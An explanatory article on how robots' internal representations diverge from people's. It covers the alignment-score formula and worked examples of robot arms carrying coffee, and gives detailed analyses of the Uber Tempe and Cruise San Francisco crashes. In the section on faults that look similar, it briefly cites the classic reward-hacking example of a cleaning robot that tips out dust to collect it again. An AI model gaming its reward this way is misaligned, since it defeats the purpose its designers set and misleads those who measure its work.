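# Self-driving cars and assistive home robots: how robots and people come to represent a situation differently, and how safety can be assured

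## What is a robot's representation, and when does it fail to match a person's?

A robot that works around people acts on an internal description of its surroundings, which roboticists call its representation. This representation includes which objects are present, what kind of thing each one is, a few measurements of each, and what each will probably do next. People also act on representations. A driver who sees someone walking a bicycle into the road registers a person, a direction and the likely next few steps, but hardly registers the colour of the bicycle. The robot's representation can differ greatly from the driver's without harm. A representation mismatch is a difference that changes what the robot does or what the person expects it to do.

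This question matters in practice for two kinds of robot. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle within stated limits without a human driver. Such systems already carry passengers on public roads, and Waymo's have driven more than 200 million miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An assistive manipulator is a robot arm, fixed, wheelchair-mounted or on a mobile base, that helps a person with tasks such as eating or fetching. The two have little hardware in common, but both must turn sensor readings into movement close to people.

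### From sensor readings to movement

When an automated car approaches a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, software with the classical design processes the scene in stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists these as sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. A well-documented example is the test system that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysed its design after one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

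A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Uber's car did this with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. These sensors complement each other. Waymo says that in its own cars, lidar supplies the geometry, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. At this stage the car has only laser returns, radar echoes and pixels, with no representation of a person or a bicycle. It then finds its position by matching the readings against a stored map, a step called localisation.

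Perception groups the readings into objects, follows each one over time, works out its speed and heading, and gives it a category. Uber's software had four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". A person walking a bicycle doesn't fit neatly into either "pedestrian" or "bicyclist".

Prediction depended heavily on that label. If the software classed an object in a travel lane as a vehicle, it generally assigned it the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary, so the object counted as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could still use her measured velocity to predict that she would cross, as long as it kept classing her as a pedestrian. The planning software then compared these predicted paths with the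 car's own and changed the car's course or speed if they met. The control software turned the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

A robot's representation is the output of perception and prediction that its planner uses. The planner works from a list of labelled, moving objects and does not go back to the pixels, so it cannot correct an earlier stage's omissions or labelling errors. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify this as one of the persistent weaknesses of staged designs, because the planner may be using abstractions that omit information the sensors captured.

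A robot arm carrying a full mug of coffee past an open laptop can go through the same stages. Cameras and joint sensors supply readings. Perception identifies the mug, the table, the laptop and a person's hand, prediction estimates where the hand is going, planning selects a path for the gripper, and the motors follow it. If perception identifies only a "mug" and a "flat object on table", the planner's shortest path may well run over the keyboard.

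### One network instead of stages

The alternative is a single learned policy, a rule for choosing the robot's next action from what it observes. In an end-to-end design, one neural network is the whole policy, mapping camera images directly to steering. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL (conditional imitation learning), which takes an image, some measurements and a high-level command and returns a driving action, with no separate perception or prediction step. The network needs the command because the same view of a junction requires different steering depending on whether the route goes left or straight on.

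Such a network still has a representation, which consists of the numbers that pass between its layers. Engineers call these numbers an embedding. No one has labelled them or written a category for bicycles, so no one can look up whether the network has formed one.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Guan and colleagues point out that many systems now sold or published as end-to-end contain object lists, maps or occupancy grids. They are end-to-end because training tunes all of these parts together for the final driving plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a hybrid. The system's components exchange learned embeddings, but it also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a graph of the road. A separate layer uses explicit structure of this kind to check each trajectory before the car follows it.

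Companies disagree about how much explicit structure safety requires. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end networks, which go straight from sensor data to steering, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In the same article, Waymo's Thirumalai says that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez read the early operating evidence more favourably, and say that end-to-end networks had begun to beat staged systems on performance and comfort by 2024–2025. Waymo has a commercial interest in its own design, and its post reports no test results for the design it rejects. Comfort, meanwhile, is weak evidence of how a system handles rare, dangerous scenes. Either design can misdescribe a person with a bicycle, but the explicit one leaves a record that an investigator can read afterwards, with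 a label and a predicted path for every moment.

### Features, reward functions and shared representations

The mug task is the better example for defining terms precisely, because researchers on human-robot interaction have built much of their vocabulary around it. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that neither robot nor person has access to the full state of the world. Each has observations *o* and reduces them to a representation φ(*o*) that keeps what seems to matter for the task. One simple form of φ(*o*) is a list of features, which are measurable aspects of the situation such as the tilt of the mug or its distance from the laptop. A reward function scores outcomes using φ(*o*), and the robot looks for the policy that earns the highest total score.

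A made-up example shows what hangs on the list. Let *L* be the length of the mug's path in centimetres, *T* its greatest tilt in degrees, and *K* equal to 1 if the mug passes over the laptop and 0 if it does not. Say the person's own preferences amount to

score = −*L* − 2*T* − 100*K*.

For the person, a straight 60 cm path over the laptop with 5 degrees of tilt scores −170, and an 85 cm detour with the same tilt scores −95, so the person prefers the detour. A robot with features for length and tilt but none for the laptop scores these paths at −70 and −95, so it takes the straight path over the laptop.

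Now the person takes hold of the arm and guides it around the laptop. The robot can explain this correction only in terms of length and tilt. Tilt was the same on both paths, so the robot can only infer that longer paths are better. If it learns this, it will take pointless detours all over the house. Bobu and colleagues point out the general problem that a person's guidance is based on the person's representation, but the robot interprets it as if it were based on the robot's own. Imitation learning, in which the robot copies the person's actions directly, has the same problem, because those actions also depend on distinctions that the robot may not record.

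A robot and a person share a representation when they agree on the distinctions that matter for the task, such as whether a flat object should be kept away from coffee or whether someone is likely to keep walking. Their representations can otherwise differ. A lidar measures distance far more finely than a person can, and no person sees the world as a cloud of laser returns. Bobu and colleagues define the degree of agreement mathematically, by how easily the human's representation can be recovered from the robot's.

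A robot's representation probably will not come to match a person's on its own. A designer cannot list in advance every feature that some user will care about. A network that learns from raw images does not need such a list, but it needs a very large and varied set of human examples, and it may learn coincidental correlations from them.

### Four kinds of mismatch

- A missing category or feature: the car's software has "pedestrian" and "bicyclist" but nothing for a person walking a bicycle.
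- An irrelevant feature that the robot relies on: an arm trained in a kitchen where the laptop always sat on a red mat has learned to steer around red mats.
- A correctly recognised object with the wrong meaning: the car detects a vehicle on fire, finds the next lane clear and drives past.
- A person's false picture of the robot: someone sees the arm's camera pointing at the laptop and assumes that the arm will keep the coffee away from it.

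Adding features can fix an omission, but Bobu and colleagues warn that including too many makes the robot more likely to rely on accidental correlations. A feature can also be present but badly learned. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, distinguish this case from omission because the repair differs. A robot that has learned distance to the laptop poorly needs more examples of that distance, while a robot with no such feature needs to learn a new one.

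In Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, the lidar correctly detects that the lane is free, so better sensors would not help. The car needs the knowledge that people turn around at a fire. Waymo gets this from a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text together, which can prompt the car to take another route. The company also says that such models are too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial detail when used alone, so the faster part of the system has to drive without this knowledge until the prompt arrives.

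Unlike the other mismatches, a false picture of the robot is an error in the person's representation. Supervised driving products can encourage this error. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe cars that do all the driving from start to destination while the driver stays responsible and must be ready to take over instantly. After enough uneventful trips, a driver may easily start to feel like a passenger. Robots could do more to correct such impressions, but Bobu and Peng found less research on how robots can show people what they have learned than on how people can teach robots.

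### Faults that look similar

Several other faults can produce the same accident. In a sensor fault, the readings are bad, as when dirt covers a camera. In a control error, the robot's description and plan are sound, but it makes the movement badly, as when the gripper slips and the mug tips.

A badly chosen goal is harder to distinguish from a mismatch. The standard example is a cleaning robot that scores points for collecting dust, so it tips its dust out and sweeps it up again. Bobu and colleagues treat this as a failure of representation because the reward function was built on too few features. That seems right if the robot has no measure of dust on the floor, but if it has one and the reward function gives it no weight, the goal is at fault. In the mug example, a robot that lacks *K* moves identically to one that has *K* but multiplies it by zero, though an engineer can repair the second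 by changing one number.

Real failures tend to have several causes. Uber's system reported no sensor failure on the Tempe trip, and the NTSB named the human operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. But the NTSB also found that the software could not classify the pedestrian or predict her path, that it restricted emergency braking, and that the company's oversight was poor.

### The road and the home

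An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from the driving standard SAE J3016 and mentions geography, time of day and road characteristics among the possible limits. Uber limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes, roads other than highways and speeds of up to 45 mph, and excluded heavy rain and snow, but it set no limit on lighting. A person pushing a bicycle across a dry city street at night fell within all these conditions, which shows that a domain defined by roads and weather guarantees little about the people in it.

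Driverless cars can also get remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer the car. That person forms their own representation of the scene, which depends on what the car transmits.

An assistive manipulator works in a smaller space, with people much closer to it, and the two settings differ in who bears the risk.

| | Automated driving system | Assistive manipulator |
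| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is exposed? | Passengers, and everyone on or beside the road | The user, often within reach of the arm; family, carers and visitors |
| Did they choose it? | Passengers did; the others did not | Usually the user did, or a relative or care provider on the user's behalf; visitors did not |
| Can they move away? | People outside often can, if they notice in time; passengers cannot | Visitors can; a user with limited movement may not be able to, least of all while eating from the arm |
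| Are there common written rules of conduct? | Yes, traffic law | No, each household has its own habits |

Driverless cars affect people who never chose to use them, including emergency crews. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told developers in a July 2026 letter that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders.

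Rules for the machines themselves are also further along for self-driving cars than for home robots, though unevenly. New UN regulations require manufacturers of automated driving systems to run audited safety management systems (UN News, 2026), and they set a shared method for validating vehicles. The United States has no national performance standard yet. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data towards one, which is meant to replace the present patchwork of rules. For home robots there is ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard on the safety of personal care robots, but no product standard can specify a particular person's preferences, such as where she wants her coffee.

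Designers of self-driving cars can take a partial list of the distinctions that matter from traffic law, and Waymo's checking layer tests proposed trajectories against it. For a home robot, the list has to come from the people who live there, and their preferences differ. Bobu and Peng imagine one person who wants coffee as fast as possible and doesn't mind a mess, and another who would rather wait than have it spilled. Someone who lives with a robot arm can correct it every day, provided its representation can express the distinction she is correcting, whereas a pedestrian has no chance to correct a car before it reaches her.

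## How can the match between two representations be measured?

As the coffee-carrying arm showed, a robot that lacks a feature can move exactly like one that gives the feature no weight. A measure that compares the robot's representation directly with the person's could reveal a missing feature before anything spills. Bobu and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2024, starting from four requirements for the robot's representation:

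- It is complete. It contains everything about the task that matters to the person, so that the robot can at least express what the person wants.
- It contains nothing irrelevant that the robot could come to rely on by accident.
- People can teach it with little time and effort.
- People can interpret it, both while they design the robot and once it is in use.

### The alignment score

Take a state *s* of the world, such as one arrangement of mug, arm and laptop. Write *r*(*s*) for the list of numbers in the robot's representation of that state, and *h*(*s*) for the list in the person's. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

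score = −*E* − λ*d*

where *E* is the smallest value that any linear map *F* can give to the sum, over all states, of ‖*F r*(*s*) − *h*(*s*)‖².

The map *F* is a table of weights that estimates the person's numbers from the robot's, using only multiplication and addition. For each state, the engineer subtracts the estimate from the person's actual numbers, squares the differences and adds them up. *E*, the total for the best choice of *F*, measures how incomplete the robot's representation is, and it is zero when the robot's numbers contain everything in the person's. The second term discourages irrelevant information by multiplying *d*, the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, by λ, a penalty per dimension that the designer sets. A perfect match would score just below zero, and any other representation would score lower.

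Restricting *F* to linear maps serves as a proxy for the third requirement, little human effort. A large neural network in place of *F* could in principle recover the person's features from raw camera pixels, but fitting it would take a great many labelled examples from the person, far more than a linear map needs.

Interpretability does not appear in the formula. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes little extra work once a good *F* exists, because the robot can then translate its numbers into the person's terms. It could show the user a few scenes, each with its estimate of "tilted" or "near the laptop", and the user could spot the wrong estimates. The robot still has to present the translation in a form the user understands, such as words or pictures.

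Nobody can search through all possible representations to find the one with the highest score, and Bobu and colleagues offer no practical method for finding it. They present the formula as a way to compare the methods that people already use.

### A worked example

Suppose the person cares about whether the mug is tilted and whether it is near the laptop. Each is either 0 or 1, so there are four states. Suppose also that λ is 0.1.

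The first robot records only nearness. The map can reproduce nearness exactly, but its guess at tilt has to be nearness multiplied by some number *b*. In the two states where the mug is far from the laptop, the guess is 0 whatever *b* is, which is correct for the level mug and wrong by 1 for the tilted one. In the two near states the guess is *b*, while the true tilt is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The best compromise is *b* = ½, which costs ¼ in each. The total error is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, and the score is −1.6. (A map that could also add a constant would bring the error down to 1, but the formula as written has no constant.)

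The second robot records nearness and the sum of nearness and tilt. It has no separate feature for tilt, but subtracting the first number from the second gives tilt exactly. Its error is 0 and its score is −0.2. So a robot can score well without having the same features as the person, as long as simple arithmetic converts one set into the other.

If the second robot has ten irrelevant dimensions, for things like the colour of the tablecloth, the error stays at 0 but the score falls to −1.2.

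A fourth robot shows the effect of allowing only linear maps. Its first number records whether the mug is near, and its second is 1 if the mug is near or tilted but not both, and 0 otherwise. These two numbers determine tilt. When the mug is far away, it is tilted if the second number is 1, and when it is near, it is tilted if the second number is 0. No linear map can express this rule, because what the second number implies about tilt depends on the first. The best linear map leaves an error of about 1.33.

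| What the robot records | Error | Dimensions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearness | 1.5 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Nearness, and nearness plus tilt | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| The same, with ten irrelevant dimensions | 0 | 12 | −1.2 |
| Nearness, and whether exactly one condition holds | 1.33 | 2 | −1.53 |

The fourth robot has complete information but scores barely better than the robot with no information about tilt. This harsh score reflects the third requirement, since a person would have to work harder to teach this robot about tilt.

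The ranking also depends on λ. If λ is above 1.5, the first robot, which leaves tilt out altogether, scores better than the second. Bobu and colleagues used a λ of 0.0001 when they replotted earlier results, and with that value, adding a thousand irrelevant dimensions changes the score by only 0.1. Units matter too. If the person's tilt ran from 0 to 10 degrees instead of from 0 to 1, the first robot's error would be 150. A score therefore means little except in comparison with another score for the same task, in the same units and with the same λ.

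### Raw observations, features, embeddings and graphs

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and sorted the representations in them into four types.

| Type | Does it contain what matters? | Size | Ease of recovering the person's features | Can people interpret it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick it up | Very large | Hard | No |
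| Feature set | Only what someone listed or taught | One dimension per feature | Easy if complete, hard if not | Yes |
| Learned embedding | Perhaps; more likely if people supervise the training | Small, fixed by the designer | Easy if training picked out the right information | Sometimes, by the designer |
| Graph | Only what someone put in or the robot learned | Links can grow with the square of the number of objects | Easy if complete, hard if not | Yes |

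Bobu and colleagues note that learning from raw observations, such as pixels or joint positions, can take thousands of demonstrations for each task. Learning from a feature set takes much less data, but the set may be incomplete, as it was for the arm that learned to prefer long paths.

Some embeddings are trained without human judgements, on a stand-in task such as compressing an image into a few numbers and then rebuilding it. The designer hopes that numbers that are enough to rebuild the image also capture what matters to people, but nothing guarantees this. Other embeddings are trained using human judgements.

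A graph stores objects, such as "mug" and "table", and the relations between them, such as "on top of". It helps when an instruction is ambiguous or part of the scene is hidden, and an engineer can trace how one relation affected the robot's behaviour. Building and maintaining the graph takes a lot of work.

All four representations require human effort. Raw observations need demonstrations, feature sets and graphs need someone to specify their contents, and unsupervised embeddings need a designer to come up with a good stand-in task. Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structure improves alignment but always requires more effort from people. Their evidence also indicates that the structure has to be right.

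### What researchers have measured

The review found only three studies that quantify alignment. None covers graphs, and each uses a measure that is similar but not identical to the formula.

According to Bobu and colleagues, *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022) compared raw observations with embeddings trained on both human task data and stand-in tasks. The embeddings were up to 60% better aligned, though the typical gain was presumably smaller.

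The second study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), compared feature sets with raw observations. It used a real seven-jointed robot arm and tasks that depended on up to three features: height above the table, horizontal distance from a laptop and distance from a person. In one condition, an expert taught each feature separately by guiding the arm, then gave one to three demonstrations of the whole task. In the other, a neural network learned from 10 to 30 demonstrations, depending on the task, with 27 raw position readings as its input. The researchers then compared each learned reward function with the correct one at 10,000 positions spread evenly over the arm's reach.

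The 2024 review reports that the taught features had a third of the alignment error. But that error was measured in the learned reward, the single number that combines all the features, and a robot can get that number roughly right for the wrong reasons. The raw-observation condition also used a neural network instead of the linear map in the formula. The result is therefore good evidence that taught features help a robot learn what its user wants, but weaker evidence about the alignment score as defined.

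The two methods differed less in the movements they produced than in the rewards they learned. When the researchers planned 100 movements with each learned reward, the methods did equally well on the one-feature task, and the difference across all three tasks was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers excluded the easy one-feature task and reran the test. Evidently, a robot can still plan decent movements with a somewhat inaccurate reward function.

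The advantage also shrank when beginners did the teaching. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, taught the same three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real one. Their features came much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. When the robot lacked only one feature, a beginner's version of it still worked better than raw observations. When every feature came from beginners, the advantage was no longer reliable. However, the comparison favored the raw-observation network, which learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

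The third study comes closest to the formula. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an embedding on answers about which two of three arm movements were most alike. They then froze the embedding, fitted a linear map from it to a set of known features, and measured the squared error on held-back movements. In simulation, a program stood in for the person and judged similarity by four features. With enough answers, up to 1,000, the embedding predicted those features better than one trained only to rebuild its input. It needed that many because each simulated movement consisted of 2,037 numbers. With only 100 answers, it was no better than an untrained network for learning preferences. Embeddings trained on preferences alone often did worse than the untrained network, which suggests that a wrong representation can be worse than none.

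Ten volunteers then each answered 100 of these questions about movements that differed in two features. The resulting embedding predicted the features about twice as well as an untrained network, which is a weak baseline. An embedding trained on nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth, which is more encouraging for building one representation for many users.

### Whose representation, and which states?

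Nobody in these experiments measured a person's representation. The researchers knew *h*(*s*) because they had chosen it. They defined the laptop feature as 30 centimetres minus the horizontal distance to the laptop, or zero beyond 30 centimetres. The twelve beginners taught features that the researchers had described to them. The ten volunteers heard in advance which two features mattered, and Bobu and colleagues admit that they "almost 'engineered' their internal representation". This makes the agreement between the nine and the tenth less surprising.

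Outside the laboratory, an engineer has to infer *h*(*s*) from what people say, choose and do, all of which is noisy. If a user pushes a robot's arm in a direction that the robot's features cannot explain, she may care about something the robot does not record, or her hand may have slipped. A low score could therefore mean that the robot's representation is poor or that the engineer has a poor estimate of the person's representation. There is usually also more than one person to match. For a household, Bobu and colleagues suggest combining everyone's features into one list, matching each person separately, or starting from the combined list and adapting it to each person. These procedures do not work for pedestrians, because a carmaker cannot interview them beforehand.

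Even if an engineer could read people's representations perfectly, there would be another problem, because the formula gives every state the same weight. Suppose a robot arm can encounter 1,000 states, and the user's hand is under the mug in just one of them. Robot A has no feature for hands, so it loses at most 1 point. Robot B detects the hand but misjudges a harmless feature, such as whether the mug is left or right of centre, by 0.1 in every state, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It loses only 0.01 points for each misjudgement, but nearly 10 points in total. Robot A therefore gets the better score, even though it may spill hot coffee on the user's hand.

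The experiments have the same weakness, because most positions spread evenly over an arm's reach are in empty air. Similarly, situations in which a person pushes a bicycle across a dark street would make up a tiny fraction of any evenly weighted sample of road situations. A high alignment score is therefore not evidence that a robot is safe. An engineer could give dangerous states more weight, but would first have to know which states are dangerous. The worst failures may come from states nobody anticipated.

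### Does the robot need to agree about everything?

Under this score, the goal is similarity to the person. In *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, Mastrogiovanni (October 2026) argued for a weaker goal, in which two agents need to resolve only the differences that can change the outcome of their interaction.

In Mastrogiovanni's main example, an object moves at constant speed towards a hand-off point. One agent estimates the object's distance and speed, and the other estimates the time left. Each can convert its estimate into a predicted time of arrival, but all they can compare is the difference between the two predictions, which is the same for 5 and 3 seconds as for 6 and 4. That difference is enough if the agents only have to stay synchronised with each other, but not if they have to be ready when the object arrives. For example, if both predict 8 seconds and the object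 arrives after 5, the difference is zero but both agents miss the object.

In general, comparing the agents' estimates is enough for a task when any two situations that give the same comparison also lead to the same result. Otherwise, the agents need extra information from the world, which Mastrogiovanni calls an anchor. The minimum number of anchors is the number of independent ways the agents' estimates can shift that change the result but not the comparison. Here there is only one, because the comparison stays the same only if both predictions move by the same amount. The agents would still keep in step after such a shift, so that task needs no anchor. But they could miss the object, so meeting it needs one anchor, such as seeing the object pass a landmark at a known time before the hand-off. The anchor can be crude, because if the agents know that their predictions are close together,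 a yes-or-no signal that one prediction is accurate enough also limits the error in the other.

The mug example shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose tilt matters only when the mug is near the laptop. A robot that records a single number, equal to 1 when the mug is both tilted and near, has enough information to avoid a spill on the keyboard. Its alignment score is −2.1, because no linear map can recover either tilt or nearness from that number. The robot that records only nearness scores better, at −1.6, even though it cannot tell a safe pass from a spill.

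One could fairly reply that Bobu and colleagues define the person's representation as what matters for the task. If tilt and nearness matter only in combination, *h*(*s*) should therefore be that one combined number, and the robot that records it scores −0.1. The dispute is then about how to decide what matters. Bobu and colleagues go by what the person attends to, whereas Mastrogiovanni goes by what changes the outcome.

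A robot can match a person's representation and still produce a bad outcome if the person has missed something. If the user hasn't noticed a cable across the arm's path, a robot that matches her representation perfectly will not register it either, and a robot that does register it is penalised by λ for the extra dimension. Bobu and colleagues recognise that a robot may have the more complete picture, and suggest that it should then teach the person, but their formula does not reward this. Because the robot and the person can share a mistake, outcomes are a better standard for safety than how closely their representations match.

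It is also much less tested. Mastrogiovanni proves results for two agents and one fixed task, with no robot experiments, and assumes that the agents can already convert their estimates into comparable terms. The theory can show that a task needs an anchor even when no available sensor can supply one. Someone must also specify which outcomes count, which may be no easier than listing features. Mastrogiovanni accepts that a distinction irrelevant to one task may be essential to the next. A car does one job, and its engineers can list in advance many of the outcomes that matter. A robot arm that serves coffee in the morning may have to sort medicines in the evening, and each new job adds distinctions that it has to share with its user.

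## What did self-driving cars get wrong about the people they hit?

Engineers would agree that a self-driving car must above all avoid hitting people, but the distinctions it needs to do so are much harder to list. In each of three collisions, a different distinction was missing. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. A Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The public evidence is uneven. Federal investigators finished their work on Tempe years ago, but the best analysis of the San Francisco collision comes from a consultancy that Cruise hired, and the inquiries into Santa Monica have not yet reported a cause.

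### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. A self-driving Uber car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about that speed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Car's response to her |
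| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
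| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted where an object would go using the goal assigned to its label and its tracking history, the series of places where it had already been. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the history. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that a newly relabelled object would stay where it was. If the label then held for a few tenths of a second, the software had some history again and applied the goal for that label, which for both bicycles and vehicles was to follow the lane.

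The predictions therefore kept switching between an object standing still and an object travelling north in the next lane, neither of which would have met the car. The woman was walking east, towards the car's lane, and the sensors had detected a series of positions that showed this. But Uber's system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label, whereas a driver who can't tell whether a dark shape is a cyclist or someone on foot still sees it moving across the road.

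The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it could have used her measured speed to predict where she was going. The NTSB attributes this failure to the lack of a crosswalk, and found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. So besides lacking a category for a person walking a bicycle, the software was built on a false assumption about where people cross.

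This mistake also affected how the car tried to avoid her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object partly in its lane and planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was that avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

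The car hit her at 39 mph. In an emergency, its software suppressed planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies.

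A better representation would very probably have prevented the collision. From 45 mph, braking within Uber's non-emergency limits takes about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes, and the car covered that distance in a little over two seconds. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have left room for an ordinary stop. Uber later replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version classified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. The new software included many changes, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

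The crash could have been less severe even if the car had represented the situation no better. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment it recognised the emergency, with the braking building up at the faster rate Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph.

Federal investigators at the NTSB identified the operator's distraction, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, at nearly the same moment as the radar first detected the pedestrian, and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the impact.

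NTSB found management failures behind the operator's distraction and traced them to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit. The company had poor procedures for assessing risk and did too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked its recordings of operators' behaviour. NTSB also listed two other contributing factors, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The software's errors made the crash possible, but Uber knew a system under development would make errors and relied on one unsupervised person to catch them.

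Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, it had changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions after the object's label changed. This is better than adding a category for people with bicycles, because it also protects people whom the software mislabels in ways nobody foresaw. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce the impact of a collision it could not prevent, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

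### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise's software, by contrast, recognised the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her for more than half a minute before things went wrong. The details come from Cruise's (2024) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with regulators, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix. Cruise hired both firms, gave Exponent its data and kept much of the technical detail out of the public version. The timings are probably sound because they rest on video and vehicle logs, but Exponent's judgements about what was avoidable deserve more scepticism.

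Shortly before 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were stopped side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across Market Street. On the far side, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

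Before the Nissan struck the woman, Cruise's software had predicted paths for both of them that were consistent with a collision. The planner used these predictions to check for conflicts with its own car's route and found none. It did not check whether the Nissan and the woman might hit each other, or work out where she would end up if they did. The Cruise car kept accelerating, from 17.6 mph when the Nissan hit her to 19.1 mph just before it braked. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. The car braked a quarter of a second before it hit her because the software detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it had not reliably identified what was there.

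Exponent calculated that the Cruise car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the pedestrian, which was about when she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. That seems right for a human, but the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so software that braked when it detected that collision would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent says that contact "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own braking figure. It does list the failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor.

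The dragging that followed is easier to judge. After the car's sensors registered a collision, the software chose a response based partly on which part of the car had been hit. It inferred the point of impact from its tracking of objects just before contact. The woman was lying close in front of the bumper, and the lidars used for this tracking detected almost nothing of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

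A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane to avoid blocking traffic. It was already in that lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her, stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, and set off again. It reached 7.7 mph and travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

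Her feet and lower legs were in view of the car's left wide-angle camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so its description of the scene included no person under the car. Her body resisted the car's motion, traction control activated, and one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. According to Luu, whose notes cover Quinn Emanuel's full report, the software misdiagnosed this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. It responded by stopping the car immediately. Luu also notes that the pull-over could have continued for as much as 100 feet, so this second misdiagnosis limited the harm caused by the first.

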